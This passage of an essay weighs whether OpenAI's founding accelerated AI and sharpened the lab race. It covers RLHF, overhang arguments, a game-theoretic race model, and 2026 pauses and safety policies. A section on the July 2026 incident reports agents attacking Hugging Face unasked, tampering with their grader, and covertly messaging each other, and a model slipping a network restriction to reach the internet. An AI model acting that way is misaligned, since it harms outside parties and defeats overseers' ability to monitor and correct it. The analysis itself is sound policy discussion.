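In *Empire of AI*, her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao goes further and argues that only OpenAI could have produced models on this scale. Ngo rejects this, saying that she neglects Moore's law, the long-term fall in the price of computing. An experiment that cost millions of dollars in 2020 would have cost much less a few years later, and somebody curious would have run it. He is probably right, in which case OpenAI only brought large language models forward. But DeepMind's doubts suggest that it brought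 them forward by more than a few weeks. A year or two seems plausible, although nobody has calculated a figure.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs. According to Ngo, Amodei later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, supplied the cluster.

Microsoft publicly explained the investment as a way to build computing systems for very large AI models on Azure, its cloud service. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a more anxious reason in a private email to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. He wrote that he was very worried about Google's lead. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models because its own computing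 systems were not good enough, and he thought the company was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. The email became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google.

So Microsoft had a reason to spend heavily on AI whether or not OpenAI existed. Without OpenAI, it would presumably have given more money to its own researchers, who were behind, according to Scott. The investment therefore sped up AI by the difference between what OpenAI did with a billion dollars and what a slower team would have done with it. OpenAI itself probably needed the money, because it's hard to see how it could have trained GPT-3 by 2020 on donations.

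### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was free, and anyone could use it by typing into a box. Within two months, analysts were calling it the fastest-growing consumer product in history. Investors and rival companies responded immediately.

Other companies already had similar systems. Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not put it on general release. DeepMind had published a paper on another, Sparrow, in September 2022. Anthropic had a version of Claude but held it back, and Ngo credits the company for that. The main public source for this is Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a reader of Ngo's essay asked for confirmation from someone with less at stake.

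These systems show that ChatGPT did not depend on knowledge that only OpenAI had. But only LaMDA is good evidence about a world without OpenAI, because former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, who led the work on Sparrow, had also come from OpenAI. Google had held LaMDA back for a year and a half, and nothing suggests that the company was about to release it.

The most detailed published estimates of ChatGPT's effect come from an argument between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka. Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. Two months after ChatGPT's launch, he defended his work there in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, replied that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had led to about $10 billion of extra investment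 in AI.

Christiano thought this far too high, so Habryka explained his calculation. He put total spending on AI at $200–500 billion a year and guessed that it could change by about 50 per cent from year to year. He attributed half of that change, or $50–125 billion, to how well AI products did. For ChatGPT to be responsible for $10 billion, it had to account for between 8 and 20 per cent of that amount. Habryka thought it did, because it was by far the biggest AI product in years.

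Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure under that broad definition of AI spending. That was 2–5 per cent of the total, which he thought might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, for two reasons. He thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending did, and guessed that each dollar counted for three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that the launch had made the race much worse.

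Both men were guessing about a narrow question. Christiano argued that the public was bound to discover how good language models had become, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so holding back ChatGPT while the rest of OpenAI carried on might have delayed that discovery by less than four months. But if OpenAI had never existed, there would have been no GPT-4 to show the public how good the models were. The two men's figures are therefore a poor guide to the effect of founding OpenAI, which could be much larger.

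They also made their estimates before most of the money was invested. By Ngo's account, AI investment made up 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. ChatGPT did not cause all of that investment, but a forecast from early 2023 that put its effect at a few per cent of one year's spending may have left out most of the investment that followed.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

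Christiano and Habryka were really arguing about a technique. A language model fresh from training continues text. If somebody types in a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such a model into something that answers. The version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, has three stages:

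1. **Demonstrations.** People write good answers to a set of requests, and researchers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. **A reward model.** The model produces several answers to the same request and people rank them. Researchers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the rankings. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is taken to be 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 per cent.
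3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third stage includes a penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first stage. The reward for each answer is *r* − *β* log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability the model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave the answer after the first stage, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

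People find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so ranking answers is an easy way for researchers to teach a model things that are hard to specify. But RLHF rewards answers that look good to the person judging them, which worries safety researchers because some of those answers are bad.

Christiano knew about this limit and studied RLHF because of it. He expected that people would one day need AI systems to help them judge the work of other AI systems. In one proposal, called debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Every version of this plan involved training a model on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version was impractical. He wanted to get it working so that people would start on its problems. He and his colleagues began with simple tasks in simulated environments. A test on language models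 in mid-2017 was not promising enough to continue, but Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left, and by the team's next paper the method seemed ready for products.

### Whether RLHF made ChatGPT possible

Habryka said that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which few people outside the field had used. If that is right, researchers who were trying to make AI safer supplied the last technique OpenAI needed to start a boom in AI.

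Christiano denied this. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chat assistant for ordinary users, because it was easy to access, and because people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. The underlying model had also improved a good deal. He said the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good conversations. In a footnote he added later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The arithmetic is consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days, but he based the percentage only on his impression that he ranked in the top hundred people moving AI forward, and outside the top ten.

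Ngo finds this defence suspect and points to OpenAI's own results. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By this measure, RLHF improved the answers more than making the model over a hundred times larger did.

The result is striking, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which would make this a test of RLHF against imitation. That seems to be a misreading, because OpenAI's sentence refers simply to GPT-3 and its paper treats the supervised version as a separate model. The comparison shows that a small model trained to follow instructions beats a huge one that isn't, which Christiano never denied. Beth Barnes, who also works on AI safety, objected that the small model had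 been trained on the preferences of the same group of raters who then judged it. Ngo at first said that this hardly changed his point, then conceded to a reader that it might bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

Comparing two of OpenAI's other models comes closer to a fair test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 with supervised training, partly on the model's own best-rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. One user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. The comparison between the two davinci models is also imperfect, because OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

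In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot known as Sydney to its Bing search engine, and it insulted and threatened some users. Habryka treated it as a natural experiment, because Microsoft appeared to have trained it without RLHF, and he called the result commercially useless. Another participant blamed poor supervised training instead, because Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early LaMDA, both also trained without RLHF, did not.

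The best interpretation of all this may be one reader's passing guess that RLHF helps only moderately with giving good answers and much more with avoiding terrible ones. If so, measurements of average quality will understate its commercial importance, because a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about the worst thing it might say. Google, for example, had hesitated for a long time to release one.

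Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and he thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used it or something as good. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and that no laboratory focused on capability had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Habryka overlooked Sparrow, which DeepMind trained with RLHF. But Irving led that project, which strengthens Habryka's main point that the technique spread with a small group of people who knew each other.

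### The people who led the scaling

In the same exchange, Christiano said the best argument against him was instead that the larger harm, if there was any, came from safety-minded people "being involved in training language models" at all.

Ngo's history is mostly about the charge that OpenAI brought powerful AI forward. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team and had been lead author of a well-known paper on safety problems, then pushed for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. Irving agreed, and recalled that his team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and had then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo understands that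 Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

ChatGPT has a similar history. Its direct predecessor was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. A member of the WebGPT team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman argued that WebGPT was alignment research, because a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined him. A former colleague who read Ngo's essay remembered telling the people involved at the time that the argument was obviously bad.

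Parts of the charge need correcting. Mallaby's history of DeepMind lists Christiano among those who favoured the scaling that started the race, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo first wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper. He withdrew this after readers told him that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one reader said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Much of the rest is Ngo's memory or his understanding of what colleagues thought, and he admits he was too deferential to OpenAI's leaders when he worked there.

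It is also unclear how much later the scaling would have happened without the safety researchers. Sutskever was already asking for eight times as many GPUs in July 2017, and he did not need a safety argument to want them. Amodei's support surely helped, but others at OpenAI also believed in scaling.

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on supervising advanced AI, gave the fullest reply to Ngo. He agreed that alignment research had often made AI more profitable and so attracted investment. He thought this was unavoidable, because many of the faults that make a product unpleasant to use are alignment faults, and anyone who learns to fix the deep ones will fix the shallow ones too. He also defended starting with RLHF on scientific grounds. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they could not have told whether the debate had helped or the human ratings alone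 had produced the result.

This is a good defence of the research on feedback, but a much weaker defence of GPT-3. A researcher who needs a capable model to study doesn't need to be the first to build one, and could have worked with whatever Google produced a year or two later.

### The overhang argument

Some people accept that OpenAI accelerated AI but think the acceleration made the world safer. They rely on the idea of an overhang, a stock of unused resources that lets progress jump once somebody starts to use them. If computers keep improving while nobody trains large models, the first group to try can go from small models to enormous ones very quickly, because the chips already exist. If researchers train larger models all along, they use the chips as they appear, and later progress is limited by the supply of new ones.

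Christiano applied this to money and attention as well as chips. He argued that if nobody had made language models useful, people would have underestimated them for longer and then rushed in all at once. He would rather the first world-changing AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a world already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden increase. He also thought most useful safety work would happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous kind. On this view, the date AGI arrives matters less than the length of the period just before it.

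Suppose, using invented dates, that without OpenAI the first systems worth studying would have appeared in 2026 and dangerous ones in 2031, leaving five years for the most useful research. If OpenAI moved those dates to 2022 and 2030, dangerous systems would arrive a year sooner, but researchers would have eight years instead of five.

Ngo thinks this reasoning let people justify whatever they already wanted to do. He starts from the presumption that work done earlier normally lets people do more later, because work takes time. Christiano had argued that AI would gradually help to improve AI, which would make early progress compound. An overhang argument can overcome this presumption only if something else, such as the supply of chips, holds progress back later. Ngo observes that safety-minded people found reasons to speed up algorithms, then investment, then public understanding of AI, each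 time assuming that some other shortage would limit overall progress. By the end they had worked to relieve almost every possible shortage.

Chips were the most plausible of these limits, but Ngo argues that their supply grows with investment. The AI boom has redirected enormous amounts of capital, and Altman, who had argued in person and in writing that faster progress would reduce the overhang, went on to seek huge sums for new chip factories. Ngo also points to the possibility, which several leading safety researchers now take seriously, that AI systems will improve their own software very rapidly without needing more hardware. He doesn't expect this, but he argues that those who do can't also say that a shortage of chips will keep the final stage slow.

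The second reply is weaker than the first. One reader pointed out that the argument was always about the speed of progress at a given level of ability. If AI starts to improve its own software in 2028, it will have fewer chips to run on than if it starts in 2032, so it should still improve more slowly. Another reader accepted this but thought the critical period would probably coincide with the fastest growth in chip spending. If so, the attempt to use up the overhang was timed about as badly as possible. Marks, who disagreed with Ngo on much else, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

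Ngo's point about money is the most serious objection because it challenges an assumption in the example above. In that example, OpenAI moved the first date by four years and the second by only one, which makes sense if chip factories expand at the same pace however the chips are used. But if successful chatbots lead investors to build data centres years earlier, dangerous systems might arrive in 2026, and researchers would have four years instead of five. The record since 2022 looks much more like this case, in which chatbots speed up investment. A defender can still argue that a later boom would have been even more rapid, because better chips would have been available from the start. Nobody can rule that out, but the defender now needs a reason to think that later spending would have risen faster than it did after ChatGPT.

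### What an acceleration costs

To connect these dates to risk, suppose that each extra year of preparation before AGI removes 2 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe, and that a laboratory brings AGI forward by nine months. The risk then rises by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 2-point figure. Somebody who believes the overhang argument would say that the early years are worth much less than the late ones, and might value the lost months at nearly zero.

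The harm is smaller if another group would have made the same progress anyway. Let *q* be the chance that another group would have produced the same nine months of progress at the same time. The expected harm is then 1.5 × (1 − *q*) points, which is 0.75 points at *q* = 0.5, 0.3 at 0.8, and 0.15 at 0.9. If the other group would certainly have followed three months later, OpenAI is responsible for three months, or 0.5 points.

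At the same rate of 2 points a year, Christiano's estimate that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks would mean a loss of 0.04 to 0.15 points, and Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks would mean a loss of 0.3 to 0.6. The largest estimate in the discussion of Ngo's essay comes from a reader who thought that the whole community of people worried about AI, including Anthropic and DeepMind's safety staff as well as OpenAI, had brought it forward by at most 24 to 48 months. That would mean a loss of 4 to 8 points. The reader gave no calculation, only the reason that unrelated companies had been building up computing power since about 2012. All three estimates already allow for what others would have done, so multiplying them by 1 − *q* would make that adjustment twice.

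The value of *q* also depends on whose decision it is. A single engineer at OpenAI in 2019 could reasonably put it at 0.9 or higher, because a colleague would have taken over the work. But if ten engineers reason this way about each other, each concludes that taking part speeds AI up very little, and together they still bring it forward by nine months. Ngo makes this complaint about ChatGPT, arguing that the people most likely to have built it if OpenAI had not were mostly researchers who also worried about AI and also told themselves that someone else would do it. OpenAI's founders can't use the engineer's figure. They decided whether the whole group would exist, so for them *q* is the chance that people outside it would have done the same. That chance was probably lower, because in 2019 DeepMind was still training simulated creatures to hunt.

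## Whether a second laboratory made development less careful

A race is different from acceleration, because it can make laboratories less careful without making AGI arrive sooner. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 whether or not OpenAI exists. People would be safer if one laboratory built it and tested it for a year before using it than if three laboratories finished within weeks of each other and the winner tested for a month. Acceleration can also happen without a race, since a lone laboratory can reach AGI sooner by buying more chips.

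Even someone who thinks OpenAI brought AI forward by only a few weeks could object to its founding because it gave Google a reason to hurry. Hoffman made this objection in 2017 but did not work out how much caution a leading laboratory would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI's launch, provides a simple model of this.

### The race model

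Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

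In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader has an advantage *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the other team values that outcome at 1 − *e*. The other team therefore lets the leader win as long as *s* − *d* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1, which is the result in the paper.

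A lead of 0.25 means the other team could catch up by giving up a quarter of all possible precautions. With that lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Doubling the lead makes the leader perfectly safe, while doubling the enmity instead raises the chance of disaster to 75 per cent.

Enmity (*e*) is the part of the model that people can most easily change, and it was high among OpenAI's founders at the start. Musk believed that DeepMind wanted to rule the world, and someone who believes that of a rival has an *e* close to 1. OpenAI later promised in its Charter to help a careful rival finish, which was an attempt to lower *e*. Armstrong and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

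### More teams and more information

The paper also covers larger numbers of teams and three levels of knowledge. Capabilities are random, between 0 and a maximum *µ*. When *µ* is 1, the biggest possible difference in capability is only as large as the advantage a team gets from dropping every precaution. When *µ* is 4, capability matters much more and cutting corners helps less. For an enmity of 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

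| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 4 | 5 teams, *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. They can make it slightly less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot in deciding which team wins. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

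Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. This is awkward for OpenAI, whose founders promised openness, because publishing results shares useful ideas but also shows other laboratories how far behind they are.

### When a lone laboratory is the bigger danger

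In this model, a team without rivals would be perfectly safe because it gains nothing by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't state this conclusion, and their formulas assume at least two teams, but it follows from their setup. OpenAI's founders rejected this conclusion because they expected Google to be dangerous if it had no rivals.

Let *m* be the chance of disaster if a lone laboratory wins. In the example with a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance with a rival is 50 per cent, so adding a rival helps only if *m* is more than 0.5. That threshold favours the founders, because it assumes that the rival removes everything that made the lone laboratory dangerous. If Google is careless by nature and still wins the race, the pressure to hurry adds to the danger from its carelessness.

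The threshold is lower if the rival is far behind. With a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8, and a rival helps if *m* is more than 0.2. But a rival that far behind can't do much to stop Google from having AGI to itself. To prevent that, OpenAI had to get close to Google, and the closer it got, the less careful Google could be without risking its lead.

The teams in the model race to a single finish, while real laboratories release one system after another and can correct some mistakes between releases. The model also assumes that every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that a system needs some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world at all. RLHF supports this objection, because it made language models both better behaved and easier to sell. Competition gives a company strong reason to fix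 faults that annoy its customers, but much less reason to look for faults that would appear only in a far more capable system, which are the ones that could cause a catastrophe. The model is a reasonable guide to which things make racing worse, but it leaves out so much that its percentages are only illustrations.

### DeepMind's turn to language models

The first clear sign that OpenAI had changed a competitor's behaviour came in 2019 and 2020. DeepMind's most senior researchers, especially Hassabis and David Silver, had strong ideas about which algorithms would lead to AGI. They paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2, which they regarded as engineering. Then Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind.

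Irving knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times as large as GPT-2. According to a passage from Mallaby's history that Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, he could not tell his new colleagues this outright, but he urged them to catch up. He also reproduced "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. Hassabis had doubts about language, and Irving countered that people's writing contains what they have learned from their experience of the world.

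In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others took over the scaling, and Irving moved on to Sparrow. Hassabis later said he had expected RLHF to fail there because it "seemed too easy". Ngo considers Sparrow important for the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

This is close to the danger Armstrong and colleagues saw in competitors knowing about each other's progress. A man who knew how far ahead OpenAI was joined DeepMind, and DeepMind changed its plans. But that change is not in itself evidence that DeepMind became less careful. It did not release Gopher or Sparrow to the general public, and the Sparrow paper is about making a model's answers better behaved.

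OpenAI's influence may even have made DeepMind's work safer. Ngo recalls people arguing at the time that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. He suspects this was a rationalisation, since the same researchers soon applied reinforcement learning to language models. That's a fair complaint about their motives, but the argument could still be right. Researchers can read what a language model writes, and much of what it learns comes from human text. An agent that learned by hunting other agents in a virtual world would probably be harder to understand. Some of this advantage has since disappeared, because laboratories now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train language models to act on their own.

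### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is stronger evidence that development became less careful. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, built on LaMDA, a language model it had until then kept from the public. Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional example, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google began giving the public access to Bard on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that some employees who had tried Bard before its release had asked the company not to launch it.

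That same month, Google merged its two AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Hassabis. Around then he told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Mallaby concludes that once the public had taken to ChatGPT, companies no longer had much incentive to release AI gradually.

Google probably would not have released Bard when it did if OpenAI had not existed. But the caution Google gave up concerned false and offensive answers, and nobody could have caused a global catastrophe with Bard. The launch matters mainly because a company that gets used to releasing products before its own staff think they are ready may do the same with a more dangerous one.

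OpenAI had been meant to balance Google, but by 2022 it was also reacting to competition from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started. Mallaby reports that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

### Copying safety policies

Competition can also make companies more careful. Amodei has built Anthropic's public case on this possibility, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains one way it works. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

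He is describing his own company's good influence, and he gives no examples that an outsider could check. But the history of safety frameworks fits his account. These are published policies in which a laboratory names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and states the precautions it will take if its models acquire them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. Governments deserve some of the credit, because they got sixteen companies to promise such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Still, if Google had been the only laboratory, it would have had nobody to copy and less reason to worry that its researchers would leave for a more careful employer. If we blame OpenAI's founding for the competition from Anthropic, we should also credit it with Anthropic's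 framework.

Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce the change publicly. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

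Anthropic had adopted a rule much like the leader's in the race model, in which a laboratory is as careful as its lead allows. The company's next offer to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. A sensible reason for such a condition, given in Fudan University's summary of the case for a collective pause, is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors without achieving much for safety. But the same reason applies to every laboratory, so the race can continue even when all of them would like to slow down.

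Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence on others, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi objects more strongly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic races towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to set an example on safety, and so draws its competitors into racing on both capability and safety. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade if the example is still not safe enough.

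### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and also tried to interfere with the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the models OpenAI was training had been able to leave messages for one another for months, and OpenAI discovered this only after the attack.

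A laboratory that misses something like this for months is not careful enough, but it is less clear that competition was to blame. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The pressure on every laboratory to move quickly may explain this pattern. Another possible explanation is that nobody yet knows how to contain such systems. In that case, a lone laboratory could have had the same accident, though perhaps later and with more time to learn from it.

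The best evidence that the laboratories are not simply racing is that OpenAI has twice paused training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. On 20 September a model in training got around a restriction on its network and reached the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

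OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. In the race model, no team would give up part of its position like this without getting something in return.

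But these pauses followed accidents, and they were short. OpenAI also kept releasing models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A delay of weeks may be long enough to repair a known fault, but it probably isn't long enough to find out whether a new kind of system can be trusted.

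### Calls to slow down together

Many people working on frontier AI wanted a way to slow the race. In July more than 1,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other frontier laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development, and wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They had not yet agreed on when to use those tools to slow development.

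Amodei went further on 12 September. He called for laboratories to improve their models more slowly, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

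Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from such weak models. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Musk supported Amodei too, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would leave the race inside the laboratories, which is the most dangerous part, largely unchanged.

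Altman's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access is the clearest case of one laboratory matching another's safety commitment, in this case Anthropic's. OpenAI has partly kept the promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with four respected outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo are to work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the access Altman had promised, so OpenAI seems to have weakened the commitment it copied.

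Outside evaluators could still help with a problem that the race model leaves out. Its teams can learn about each other's capability, which tempts them to skimp on safety, but not about each other's precautions. If OpenAI could verify that Anthropic was testing its models for longer, it could do the same with less risk of falling behind, and each could make its own caution depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues note that with enough coordination teams could agree to leave the Nash equilibrium. Such an agreement is much easier to keep if someone can check that the teams are following it.

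On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

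Anthropic's six-week pause, unlike OpenAI's pauses, did not follow an accident at the company. It also came only nine months after Anthropic had said it might not pause without a significant lead, which it does not have. Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If they are three months apart, a six-week pause is half the gap between them.

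Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was such a large sacrifice. No outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October document for investors, before it sold shares to the public, and it released new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement to investors would be a legal risk. Holding back the Mythos model earlier, from February to June, may have been a larger sacrifice. Amodei has said that it probably lost the company a good part of a lead of several months.

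Six weeks is also much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a real difference. Laboratory leaders know they can hardly give up that much time while others carry on. Amodei wants Congress to require slower development. On the day of his announcement, OpenAI said that companies need shared standards so that the more careful ones are not at "a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*). Critics want laws for a different reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about, and asks why anyone should let the industry police itself.

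In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still make the founders' old argument that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They now want many companies to compete and all of them to accept limits. That is a better plan than relying on competition alone, but it needs an authority that can enforce the limits, and OpenAI's founding did nothing to create one.

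### A race without OpenAI

Google would probably have faced a race eventually even if OpenAI had never existed. Facebook had offered more than Google for DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft was afraid of falling behind. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind before Google did, so he might well have funded another competitor instead. But without OpenAI, he would have had no quarrel with Altman and might never have founded xAI.

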